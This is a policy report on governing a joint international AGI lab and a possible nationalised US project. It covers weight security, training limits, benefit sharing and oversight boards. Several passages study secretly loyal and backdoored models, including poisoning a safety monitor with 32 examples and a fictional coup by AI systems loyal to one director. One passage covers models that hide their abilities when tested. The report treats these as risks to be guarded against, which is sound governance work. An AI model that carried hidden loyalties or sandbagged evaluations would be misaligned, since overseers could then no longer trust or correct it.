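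Whoever creates the key could keep a copy. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) demonstrates a way to prevent this with three sites. Each site adds its own secret part to a joint key, so no site ever holds the whole key, and all three must contribute to decrypt a result. Any one site can therefore block decryption, so a joint lab would need a version that still worked with up to three founders missing.

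### Weights in use

A split key protects weights in storage, but ordinary chips have to unlock them to run the model. Whoever controls the machines while the model runs may be able to copy the unlocked weights. If the US made one copy, it could run that model on its own computers without asking the other founders again. The split key is therefore most useful for a model that the lab has stopped running, for instance during a pause, and even then only if inspectors can confirm that no unlocked copy remains.

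Homomorphic encryption, the technique in the 2026 demonstration, lets a computer calculate with scrambled numbers without unlocking them. For a small statistical model, it matched the ordinary result to within two trillionths. But *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018) dismissed it for training large neural networks because it needed far too much extra computation, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed shared control of a model as unsolved.

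The lab could instead split the model between sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes an arrangement in which one monitored data centre runs a small but crucial part of the model, such as a single layer, while other sites run the rest. A country that seized those other sites would have an incomplete model. It could try to train a replacement for the missing part, so the protection depends on how hard that would be. A frontier lab's engineers might find it fairly easy, since they would know how the original worked.

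Another approach, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls "model locking", is to make chips that never let unencrypted weights out. The chips encrypt the weights during training, and several parties must jointly approve any release. To defeat this, a host government would have to extract the secret key from a chip. It could try on as many chips as it liked in its own laboratories, and Aarne and Petrie warn that breaking a single device might be enough to get a powerful model out. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tamper-proof enclosure around each chip, but acknowledges that several technical problems remain.

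Members could also share control over the start of training. As Belfield describes it, the chips would begin a frontier run only after all parties had approved it with cryptographic signatures. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares this to the locks on nuclear weapons that several people must open together. The signatures would offer little protection unless the signers could tell a safety experiment from the training of a new frontier model. To do that, they would need details of the run that the developer might prefer to keep secret.

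### Rules against loyal models

MacAskill's draft treats limits on the model specification as a major decision, such as a rule that the AI should not be loyal to any single country or person. If officials seized a data centre, an AI that followed this rule would refuse to help them lock out the other founders. But they could retrain the model if they had unlocked weights. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that technical staff often retrain models during ordinary research, and that any such retraining could produce a model that breaks the original rules. The rule is therefore a better defence against people who can only give the AI instructions than against people who can change it.

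Members would also need to check that the model followed the rule in the first place. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, which summarises a paper by Kwon and colleagues, defines a model as having a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately trained it to advance a particular actor's interests without telling the people who use or audit it. The paper cites an ambiguous case from July 2025, when xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. xAI said it had not intended this.

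Tests have so far been poor at finding loyalties deliberately trained into AI models. Kwon and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Lamerton and Roger trained small models to favour someone under specific conditions. Auditors who could only question the models could not reliably tell them from normal ones. Asking directly never worked, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind of loyalty to look for. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman report in *conflict of interest* on another experiment, in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model. The auditors with access to its weights and training data found the goal, but the team that could only query the model did not. Researchers planted the loyalties and the goal for these experiments, and a director with far better AI might hide a loyalty more skilfully, though auditors would have better tools too.

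Dillingham and colleagues worry that government evaluators have no incentive to check whether a model is loyal to their own government. Shared ownership would help, because Dutch evaluators would have a strong incentive to check whether the model favoured the US government. Each founder's team would need the weights and the training data to do this, and every extra team with access would make theft easier. The founders could reduce this risk by examining the model together in one secure building.

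Each founder could also keep a digital fingerprint of the finished weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model. Comparing fingerprints would reveal later tampering, but not a loyalty the model already had when training ended. Members could not simply leave the monitoring to another AI, either. Kwon and colleagues cite research in which 32 poisoned training examples were enough to plant a hidden weakness in a safety monitor.

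### How a few leaders could take power

Seizing control of a country has always required the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse. Forethought's 2025 paper argues that advanced AI could remove the need for their cooperation in three ways. Leaders could replace their staff with AI that obeys only them. They could give AI systems secret loyalties before other institutions use them. They could also keep the strongest AI abilities in hacking, weapons design and political strategy for themselves.

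The paper's illustrative scenario combines all three. The US government puts frontier development under one director, Nathan Reeves, who gradually replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He orders these systems to make every later generation secretly loyal to him. Outside experts can't find the loyalties, because no other organisation has comparable AI. The armed forces use the systems in drones, tanks and communications, and when Reeves disagrees with the president over a foreign conflict, robots loyal to him surround the White House.

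A joint lab's director could follow the same steps, and the result might be worse. If all nine founders equipped their armed forces with the lab's models, all nine forces could end up using models secretly loyal to the director. Split keys and scattered data centres would not prevent this, because the director would be using the model with the members' permission, and every site would run a copy with the same loyalty.

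The scenario is fiction and depends on AI that outperforms the best human experts in the relevant fields. Armed forces would also have to hand over a great deal to autonomous systems, but perhaps not everything, since some past coups needed only a few battalions. The forum post *mythos and ai enabled coups* predicts that as models with strong hacking abilities spread to more developers and eventually the public, a much smaller group will be able to cause political disruption at a well-chosen moment, though such disruption is much less than taking over a state.

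Several of Forethought's remedies would suit a joint lab:

- Separate teams control different stages of development, and more than one person reviews all code.
- Nobody may use a model without safeguards unless several people approve, and the lab logs every use.
- The director gets no stronger AI than the employees, auditors and member governments can use.
- The AI alerts independent outsiders if anyone asks for help with a coup.

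In a joint lab, those outsiders could be all nine governments. A director who wanted to suppress an alert would then have to deceive or win over officials in nine capitals.

Exclusive rights conflict with another remedy, Forethought's proposal that armed forces buy AI from several independent developers so that a secret loyalty in one developer's AI could not affect every weapon. Members of a joint lab would have only one frontier developer to buy from. They could use older or smaller models from other companies in weapons, or ban the lab's models from controlling weapons at all. Either option would weaken their militaries, which they might be unwilling to accept if China was close behind.

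### Threats by other members

If the technical safeguards failed, the other founders could still punish the US, for instance by cutting off chips and chip-making machines. MacAskill also lists cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war as threats that some countries might make against a purely American project. If the US seized the joint lab, it would in effect become such a project.

Economic threats would work best before a seizure. An embargo would stop new chips from arriving, but the US could keep running the lab's models on its existing chips for years. If AI was improving itself within months, the embargo would take effect too late. Aarne and Petrie similarly argue that a rival state should use its economic and military strength early, because it will have less to bargain with once it has fallen far behind.

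Military threats would be faster but hard to believe. Most of the smaller founders depend on the US for their defence, and Britain is the only one with nuclear weapons. None would be likely to bomb a data centre in Texas over a broken voting rule. But they might take greater risks if they expected to lose their independence permanently. The US could not rule that out, so even doubtful threats might deter it somewhat.

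Fear of an accident could also restrain the US. In Aarne and Petrie's simplified model of two rival blocs, breaking an agreement restarts a dangerous race. If each side values winning about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance, and the side that defects first has at most a 75% chance of winning, they find that a perceived catastrophe risk of about 10% could be enough to keep both sides in the agreement. A host that had seized half the lab might expect better odds. If its chance of winning were 95%, and losing and catastrophe both count as zero, the risk of catastrophe would have to be above about 30% to deter the seizure.

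Punishing the lab's leaders would be easier than punishing a state, provided the host country cooperated. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists criminal prosecution as the main consequence for insiders who tamper with AI systems. If the lab's staff had immunity from national courts, as CERN's do, its treaty would need an exception for such tampering. The treaty could also let courts in any member state try the leaders, in case the host protected them.

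### What the lab could use today

Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and found that those most needed to verify a treaty were also the least developed.

| Safeguard | Possible now | Still needs research |
|---|---|---|
| Spread-out data centres | Building them, and inspecting them on site | Little, though construction takes time |
| Kill switches | Cutting a site's power, if the host lets foreign staff do it | Off-switches inside chips that a host can't remove |
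| Split keys | Locking stored weights | Running large models without exposing the weights |
| Shared control of training | Signed approvals that staff must check | Chips that refuse unapproved runs; no prototype exists |
| Rules against loyal models | Written rules, and audits with full access | Reliable detection of secret loyalties |

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop hardware that measures and limits computation on the chip itself, and that this hardware would take another four years to become widespread. If off-switches took as long and work on them began in early 2027, they would become widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. A joint lab could equip its own data centres sooner by buying the first chips with off-switches, but it would probably have to start with chips that lacked them.

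Until then, the founders would have to rely mostly on people. Each could station engineers at every site, with the authority to cut the power and a duty to report unexplained copying or unapproved runs. The host's police could remove them within an hour, but the other founders would then know a seizure had begun. While the US still needed their chips and money, the other founders could also refuse to let the lab train anything larger there until the data centres in the other member states were running.

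## Who decides what outsiders may build, and what do they receive?

A joint lab with exclusive rights needs a limit below which anyone may train a model. Whoever sets that limit governs companies and countries that have no vote in the lab. In MacAskill's draft treaty, published by Forethought, the lab sets the limit. Member countries may train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP only if the lab approves and can verify that they aren't giving the model the ability to "meaningfully automate" AI research. The lab may change the limit as it learns more about AI and as training methods improve.

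MacAskill's list of major decisions doesn't include changing the limit or approving a run, so the US could do both with its 52% of the votes. It could approve an American company's run and refuse a German company's without the consent of any other founder.

### How large is 10²⁷ FLOP?

Few developers, if any, had trained a model that large by December 2026. The largest training run known to the research organisation Epoch AI is xAI's Grok 4, at about half the limit. On 4 December, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier (机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026)). Outside estimates are higher. David Sacks associates leading models with roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). In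 a reply in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov guesses about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Anthropic's Fable 5.0 and 1.5 × 10²⁷ for the company's next large model.

| Training run or limit | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Limit that Anthropic proposes for safety laws | 10²⁵ |
| Limit in California's and New York's AI safety laws | 10²⁶ |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Below 10²⁶ |
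| Fable 5.0, Nesov's guess | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4, by Epoch AI's estimate | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| MacAskill's limit | 10²⁷ |
| Anthropic's next large model, Nesov's guess | 1.5 × 10²⁷ |

MacAskill wants members to ban all frontier training outside the lab, but this limit would have allowed most or all of the frontier training done in 2026.

The limit would also become weaker every year. If training methods kept improving at the rate cited earlier, the lab would have to lower it to 10²⁶ FLOP by 2028 and 10²⁵ by 2030 to keep it equally strict. If the lab left the limit unchanged until 2030, developers could legally build models that would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train today.

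Progress can also come in jumps. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), by the AI company Magic, reports matching DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading Chinese base model, with about 50 times less computation, at a cost of about $500,000. If the same reduction were possible at the frontier, the joint lab would need to cut its limit from 10²⁷ to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at once. The reduction might be smaller at that scale, because Magic's largest run used about 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousand times less than the current limit.

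Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, according to 机器之心. The developer would still need a great deal of computing power to produce training data, to do reinforcement learning (the later stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well), and to run experiments, which a limit on single runs would not count.

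The larger gap is that MacAskill's ban on automating AI research applies only above 10²⁷ FLOP, so a company could legally train an automated AI researcher with 10²⁶. The lab could instead test the abilities of all models above a low FLOP limit and use the results to decide which to forbid. MIRI's draft agreement has a similar lower tier, with monitoring from 10²² FLOP.

### Measuring ability instead of size

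Developers who want to stay below a limit on ability have a reason to make their models look weak. AI companies are already arguing about which measurements would stay reliable despite this incentive. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits.

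One drawback of using loss is that it doesn't reflect what a model learns after the loss is measured. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902), but scored 137 on a broad index of abilities, against o3's 149. A limit set between the two losses would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Kaplan also argues that developers could make their loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for low loss. To lower a finished model's score, they would have to sell a worse product or cheat on the test.

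Tests of finished models come late, though, because by then a dangerous model would already exist and someone could steal it. The lab would also need to test models at intervals during training.

The lab would also have to decide what "meaningfully" means. OpenAI's agents already complete almost half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so a strict reading would forbid models that companies use today, while a loose one might allow anything short of a fully automated researcher. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these abilities are becoming harder to measure, which leaves more to the judgement of whoever runs the test.

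### Regulating one's own rivals

The lab would be a poor choice to run the approval process for outside projects, because its owners would profit from refusals. Suppose a French company asks to train a large model that would reduce the lab's profits by $10 billion a year. The US, with 52% of the equity, would lose $5.2 billion a year if the lab approved the request.

The company would also have to reveal its methods to a competitor. When the nonprofit evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explains in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The joint lab would be another AI developer, and it could demand the same evidence unredacted.

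A milder version of this conflict has arisen in American politics. In October 2026, Sacks complained that Anthropic had written a safety bill whose 10²⁵ limit would eventually catch startups (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). McCandlish replied that the lower limit would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because it trains efficiently and more of its models would newly come under the law, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Congress can listen to both and decide for itself, whereas the developer would decide under MacAskill's treaty.

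A separate regulator could set the limit on what outsiders may build, judge requests and keep companies' secrets from the lab. CIGI's draft convention gives standards and monitoring to an agency outside its lab. In 1974, the United States split up its Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety.

The Acheson-Lilienthal panel combined the two roles so that its Authority would learn of new dangers first. A separate regulator could learn of them by requiring the lab to report its findings and employing some people who have trained large models. But separation would achieve little if the US also held 52% of the regulator's votes. Equal votes for the nine founders would at least require five governments to agree.

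The principle that a few members may stop work but many must agree to proceed is also poorly suited to setting the limit on what outsiders may build, because lowering the limit may prevent a disaster but also removes the lab's competitors. The regulator could let a few members lower the limit for 90 days, then require a larger majority and published evidence to keep it there.

### What "good standing" means

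Countries that stay out of the lab would still have to follow its main rule to trade with its members. MacAskill calls countries that comply "in good standing", but gives two versions of the requirements. In the main proposal, a country must agree to stop training frontier models. The draft treaty requires that a country has verifiably not tried to train models above the limit without permission, and has not committed cyberattacks or other aggression against members.

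Eligibility depends on a country's promises under the main proposal, but on its past conduct under the draft treaty. MacAskill sets no time limit on past offences, so a government that hacked a member's ministry ten years ago might never qualify. The word "verifiably" also implies that a country must let inspectors in, though it would have no say over who they were.

Whether a country is in good standing is a major decision, which requires a two-thirds vote that the other members can't reach without the US. MacAskill doesn't specify what happens if the vote fails. If a country has to win a vote to gain the status, the US can keep out any country it dislikes. If a country keeps the status until members vote to remove it, the US can protect an ally that cheats.

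| | Member country | Non-member in good standing | Country not in good standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the lab's models | Yes | Paid and restricted, to models the lab chooses | No |
| Trade in AI and products made with it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia H100 chips or better | Yes | No | No |
| Profits | In proportion to investment | A share of 10% of the equity | None |
| Promise not to use AI against its sovereignty | Yes | Yes | No |
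| Influence over decisions | Votes | None promised | None |

The benefits also include a promise of "a fair share of newly-valuable resources", which MacAskill doesn't define.

The chip rule could make the offer unattractive to China, which can currently buy the H200, a better chip than the H100, under licence. If only members could buy such chips and China did not join, it would lose hardware it can get today as well as giving up frontier training.

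Losing good standing would do a country more harm as AI spread through the economy. In 2026, a ban on AI-related trade would mostly affect chips, software and data centres. If AI later designed most medicines and ran most factories, the same ban could cover almost everything a country buys or sells. That would give countries a strong reason to obey, but it would also let the lab's members ruin a country's economy over a disputed training run. The members could limit the penalty to chips and frontier models at first, and extend it only if the country kept training.

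The promise on sovereignty should not depend on a country's good standing. A government that expected to lose that promise after a dispute would have a reason to build its own military AI beforehand, which the arrangement is meant to prevent.

### What the benefit formula would pay

Countries in good standing would share the 10% of equity reserved for them, with half divided equally and half in proportion to population. If all 193 members of the United Nations qualify, and the nine founders take none of this equity because they have their own shares, it would go to 184 countries with about 7.5 billion people.

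India, with about 1.47 billion people, would get 0.027% from the equal half (5% ÷ 184) and 0.98% from the other half, because it has 19.6% of the eligible population. Bhutan, with about 800,000 people, would get the same 0.027% from the equal half and almost nothing from the other.

| | India | Bhutan |
|---|---|---|
| Equal half | 0.027% | 0.027% |
| Population half | 0.98% | 0.0005% |
| Total share of the lab | 1.01% | 0.028% |
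| Payment if the lab distributed $1 trillion a year | $10.1 billion | $277 million |
| Payment per person | About $7 | About $350 |

Dividing half the money equally among states gives small states much more per person, which may help win their support, but most people outside the lab live in large states. Dividing the whole 10% by population would give everyone about $13.

The US share of the same $1 trillion would be $520 billion, or about $1,500 per American. The US would have paid for its shares, while India and Bhutan would get theirs free. Even so, $7 a year would be poor compensation for an Indian who lost a job to the lab's models. The payments would matter much more if AGI made the lab's profits ten or a hundred times larger.

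### Ruling with 9% of the world's people

The nine founders have about 770 million people, roughly 9% of the world's 8.3 billion. India alone has almost twice as many. Money would not give the other 91% any say over the limit, the penalties or the models they could use.

Reserving seats for non-members would change the most. Suppose regional groups of non-members elected four governments to vote alongside the nine founders on major decisions, and each decision needed two thirds of the thirteen votes, which means at least nine. The founders could still act together, but if one of them objected, the other eight would need at least one outsider's vote. The US would probably refuse to let four more governments see the lab's secrets. It might accept the seats if their holders voted only on the training limit, good standing and benefits, which involve fewer secrets.

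A consultative assembly would be easier to accept but much weaker, because the board could ignore its advice. Every country could speak in it, as in Intelsat's Assembly of Parties. The treaty could at least require the board to answer objections in writing before changing the limit.

Appeal rights would help a country without allies. Suppose the lab accused Brazil of a 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP training run, and Brazil replied that it had trained several smaller models. Independent judges could examine the records, and Brazil could keep trading until they ruled. The judges would find it harder to decide what counts as "aggressive action", so the treaty would need a narrower definition. They also could not make the US obey a ruling, though ignoring one would embarrass it.

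MacAskill proposes an interim treaty that members must replace within five years of AGI. If AGI arrived in 2030, outsiders might have to wait until 2035 for new terms, and by then the lab might no longer need anything from them. MacAskill also doesn't promise non-members a place in those negotiations. A conference three years after the lab opened, with every country in good standing invited, would give them a better chance to negotiate.

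### The defence of a small start

MacAskill defends the founding group by arguing that the likely alternative is one country deciding everything. A UN-led project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but MacAskill considers it less feasible and fears that the Security Council would deadlock. Intelsat's quick start and the failure of the atomic plan support this view. A country outside the lab might also reasonably prefer nine governments that have promised it trade and profits to one that has promised nothing.

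This is a good argument for negotiating with few countries, but it doesn't justify every power they would take as founders. The founders could write appeal rights, a separate regulator and an earlier conference into the treaty without inviting a tenth government to the negotiations. Some of these changes would restrict the US, which might object, but none would take away its majority on ordinary decisions inside the lab.

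The founders would also need outsiders' cooperation. Another commenter on backslashN's post points out that secret projects are easier to hide if frontier models need less computation than governments had assumed. A government would then have fewer chips to conceal, and it would have more reason to start a secret project if it saw the limit as a way to protect American profits.

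## How might a nationalised AGI project be governed?

If one government built AGI by itself, no foreign state would have a vote, so any limits would have to come from that government's own laws, legislature, courts and staff. The most detailed design for such limits is for the United States. As of December 2026, the US government has not taken over frontier development, but it has gained a good deal of influence over the companies that do it.

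### Degrees of state control

A government can control AI development without owning an AI company. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes outright seizure as the far end of a scale of government control, and argues that who holds the models, who may use them and who approves their release matter more.

| Degree of control | What the government can do | American example |
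|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Make developers report safety tests and large computer clusters | An executive order of 2023, which President Trump reversed in January 2025 |
| Contracts | Buy models and bargain over their use | The Department of War's contracts with AI companies |
| Permission | Delay a release or restrict who may use a model | The temporary restriction of Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026 |
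| Compulsory orders | Make companies put government work first | Possible under the Defense Production Act |
| Part ownership | Hold shares in a company | The government's stake in the chipmaker Intel |
| A single project | Direct all frontier development | None so far |

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept contracts for national defence. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the president can also use it to direct essential materials and services. If the government directed the best AI chips to its own project, other developers could no longer do frontier training, even though no law forbade it. Experts disagree about whether the act permits this without approval from Congress or the courts.

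A government may have less control over a company by owning shares than by issuing compulsory orders. With a tenth of the shares, it could still lose a shareholders' vote, whereas compulsory orders could redirect the company's work without any public ownership. In June 2026, Trump expressed interest in public stakes in the leading AI labs. Mike Masnick called this hypocritical for a party that campaigns against socialism in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026).

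### The Department of War and Anthropic

A dispute over contract terms showed how far the government would go short of a takeover. Anthropic had supplied its model Claude to the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) but barred its use for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused. On 3 March, he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department then ordered its removal within 180 days.

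The courts have split. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority took seriously Hegseth's argument that a heavily restricted model might shut down during a military operation.

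Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars. On 13 October, it asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

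The department punished Anthropic by refusing to use its products, so the company lost a customer but kept its rules. The government still seems to have needed the company. The Cairo Review cites reports from June that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. In a nationalised project, no supplier could refuse the government's demands, so limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons would exist only if the government imposed them on itself.

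### What has changed since 2024

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. No such programme has followed, and officials have instead extended their influence case by case.

An executive order of June 2026 lets developers give the government access to new models before release, through a voluntary 30-day process. The order does not require a licence, though some AI executives reportedly believe the government now expects early access. Around the same time, the government had Anthropic temporarily restrict Fable 5, a public version of Mythos, because officials thought someone had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic considered the problem too limited to justify the restriction. The Cairo Review describes the decision as improvised between cloud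 providers, AI labs, intelligence agencies and the White House, with no settled rule about who had the final say.

AI companies signed a voluntary accord in September that provides for internal and external reviews (Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026)). The following week, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, which plans to consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)).

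Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force has told AI labs to report incidents. The force's 120 days end around mid-February 2027. Clayton, who leads the force, also oversees intelligence agencies that want to use the most capable models, and so has a reason to play down the models' risks.

Several kinds of event could push the US government to take more control of AI development: a model with widely recognised dangerous abilities, a large training run that officials learned about too late, military dependence on the models, or a Chinese breakthrough. The Cairo Review considers a full takeover unlikely without a crisis. If that is right, the government would set up a national project in a hurry, with little time to design its oversight if no one had already done so.

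### State steering in China

Beijing has less need to seize its AI companies because it already has many ways to direct them. It can allocate computing power, require companies to register models, review their data and security, and decide what state bodies buy. A takeover might also drive away the best researchers and slow the work. The Cairo Review therefore expects "state steering" to continue. On this view, China is further from formally nationalising its AI companies than many American analysts assume, though it is closer than the US to controlling such companies in practice.

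Beijing might take more control of Chinese AI labs if an indispensable lab resisted its guidance, a model caused a serious incident, a crisis broke out over Taiwan, or American labs crossed a dangerous threshold first. It might also do so if Chinese labs moved too much of their computing abroad. Even then, it would probably begin with tighter licensing and direct instructions.

Each government may also mistake the other's supervision of its labs for preparation for war. Chinese analysts already cite the Anthropic dispute and the company's engineers working inside the NSA as proof that American labs serve the state. American analysts say much the same about Chinese labs, although the Cairo Review essay finds no evidence that those labs work closely with the Chinese military. If both governments acted on these impressions, they could bring about the takeovers they feared.

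### A board that can refuse

Hastings-Woodhouse's September 2025 design draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. It assumes that the US government has put AGI development into one project under its direct control, but Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether it should. The project would keep measuring how hard alignment is, stay ready to abandon the race if the evidence showed that it could not build AGI safely, and plan from the start for what would happen after AGI.

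A civilian-led board of technical experts would mainly decide whether the project could train a large model at a new level of computing power and whether it could use a finished model internally for particular research. An act of Congress would make the board's decisions binding. Members would have the same access to data centres, staff and information as on-site contractors.

The board would judge only technical safety. It could stop a training run, for instance, but not decide whether to negotiate with China afterwards. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that technical and political questions overlap, because members who feared a Chinese lead might accept more risk without meaning to.

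Choosing the members would be difficult. In a survey of 111 AI experts that the design cites, most had not heard of basic concepts in the study of catastrophic risk, and those who had heard of them saw the risks very differently. An administration that wanted quick approvals could therefore appoint distinguished researchers who had never studied the dangers. To prevent this, the design calls for members with specific expertise in catastrophic AI risks, drawn from independent safety organisations such as METR, the government's AI standards centre, and agencies that test defence technology.

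### Three American precedents

Hastings-Woodhouse compares the board with three bodies that have overseen nuclear technology.

| Body | Members | What it oversees | Are its decisions binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Committee (1945) | A civilian-led group, with four physicists as advisers | Nuclear policy during the Manhattan Project | No, it advised the president |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Up to five experts in nuclear safety | The government's nuclear weapons facilities | No, but the Department of Energy must give it access and answer its recommendations |
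| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Five commissioners, with no set qualification | Nuclear power plants | Yes |
| Proposed AGI board | Experts in catastrophic AI risks | The government's AGI project | Yes |

The Interim Committee is mainly a warning. The four physicists on its advisory panel were not full members, and the committee did not have to follow their advice, whereas the experts on an AGI board would hold the votes. Many scientists on the Manhattan Project disagreed with the panel's support for using the bomb against Japan, but could only protest in reports and petitions.

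The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is a better model for appointments. The president nominates its members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to one party. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a better model for authority, since its rules bind the plants it oversees. It has nearly 3,000 employees to apply those rules at 54 plants, while the AGI board would oversee a single project and could make the main decisions itself.

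None of the three bodies had binding power over the government's own weapons work. Congress gave a regulator binding power over commercial plants, but limited the experts at the weapons facilities to an advisory role. The proposed board would need binding power over a government project, and a president who considered that project vital to national security would have to give up the right to overrule the board.

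The president might also be able to start the project without Congress, if the Defense Production Act is as broad as some readings suggest. The board would need a new law, so training could be well under way before anyone had the authority to refuse it.

### Four checkpoints

The board would vote at four points in the life of each model:

- before pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns from an enormous body of data;
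- after pre-training, before the builders improve the model's performance and add safety features;
- before anyone uses the model inside the project, for example to speed up research;
- before the model receives wider permissions, such as access to more systems, data or computers.

At each checkpoint, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, and a supermajority would have to accept it. If the teams could not show that the next step was safe, the project would stop. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly requires reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. The AGI board would set its own limits for each kind of risk. The teams would also have to submit an emergency plan for dangers that appeared after internal use began.

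The board would need only a simple majority for reversible decisions, such as adopting a new test, but a supermajority to resume training after a pause. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't specify the size of the board or of the supermajority. Suppose the board copied the five seats and the three-per-party limit, and a supermajority meant two thirds of the votes. Four members would have to agree, so no party could reach a supermajority alone. But if one party held three seats, the president left the other two empty, and the law counted only sitting members, that party could approve everything.

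Four separate votes would also slow down safe models. If each of five members independently misjudged a model 10% of the time, and four had to approve it, the board would wrongly block a safe model about 8% of the time at each checkpoint, and about 29% of the time at one or more of the four. A dangerous model would almost never pass all four. If the members instead always made the same mistakes, they would wrongly block only 10% of safe models but let 10% of dangerous ones through.

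The members could easily all make the same mistake, because a model may be able to tell when someone is testing it and hide its abilities or behave well until it is in use. The design includes the admission that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. A project that followed these rules would therefore probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts this delay, but a government that had founded the project to beat China might not, and would have reason to press the board to accept weaker evidence.

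### Who could pause the work

Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could halt a training run by giving the order to one designated person, who would carry it out. Senior staff would take turns in this role and have no contact with the model while serving, in case the model had learned to manipulate people.

Extending the pause would take progressively more senior approval. Within an hour, the worker might have to justify it in a report to the audit and risk teams. If those teams found the concern credible, they would refer it to the board and a senior official of the executive branch within several more hours. The board would decide whether to extend the pause or resume work.

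Airlines have trained junior crew to speak up since a series of fatal accidents in the 1970s, and many construction firms let workers stop a job they think is unsafe. In an AGI project, a spy or saboteur could abuse the right to stop work. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore offers a weaker version in which staff request a pause and reviewers answer quickly. That would be enough if dangers developed over days, but perhaps not if an AI system could improve itself beyond human control within hours.

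The president could also order an immediate halt, for instance during a crisis with a country that feared the project. The data centres would not be connected to outside networks, so a remote switch would not work and the president would have to act through the same designated person. A second person on duty at each site would make it harder for illness, a bribe or a refusal to block the order.

### Reports, dissent and audit

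The people who decide on pauses depend on information from the technical teams, so those teams would have to report at regular intervals, such as every quarter. They would also have to report whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability, or when "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better training methods, had grown by a set multiple. The design does not specify the multiple, but in 2025 OpenAI's policy used two, Anthropic's four and Google DeepMind's six. If effective compute grew a hundredfold, those rules would trigger six, three and two reports respectively.

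For emergencies, the project could adapt CRITIC, a US government system that gives urgent warnings priority over other messages. In its first year, around 1959, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour. The State Department still runs exercises that aim to deliver a message in less than ten minutes.

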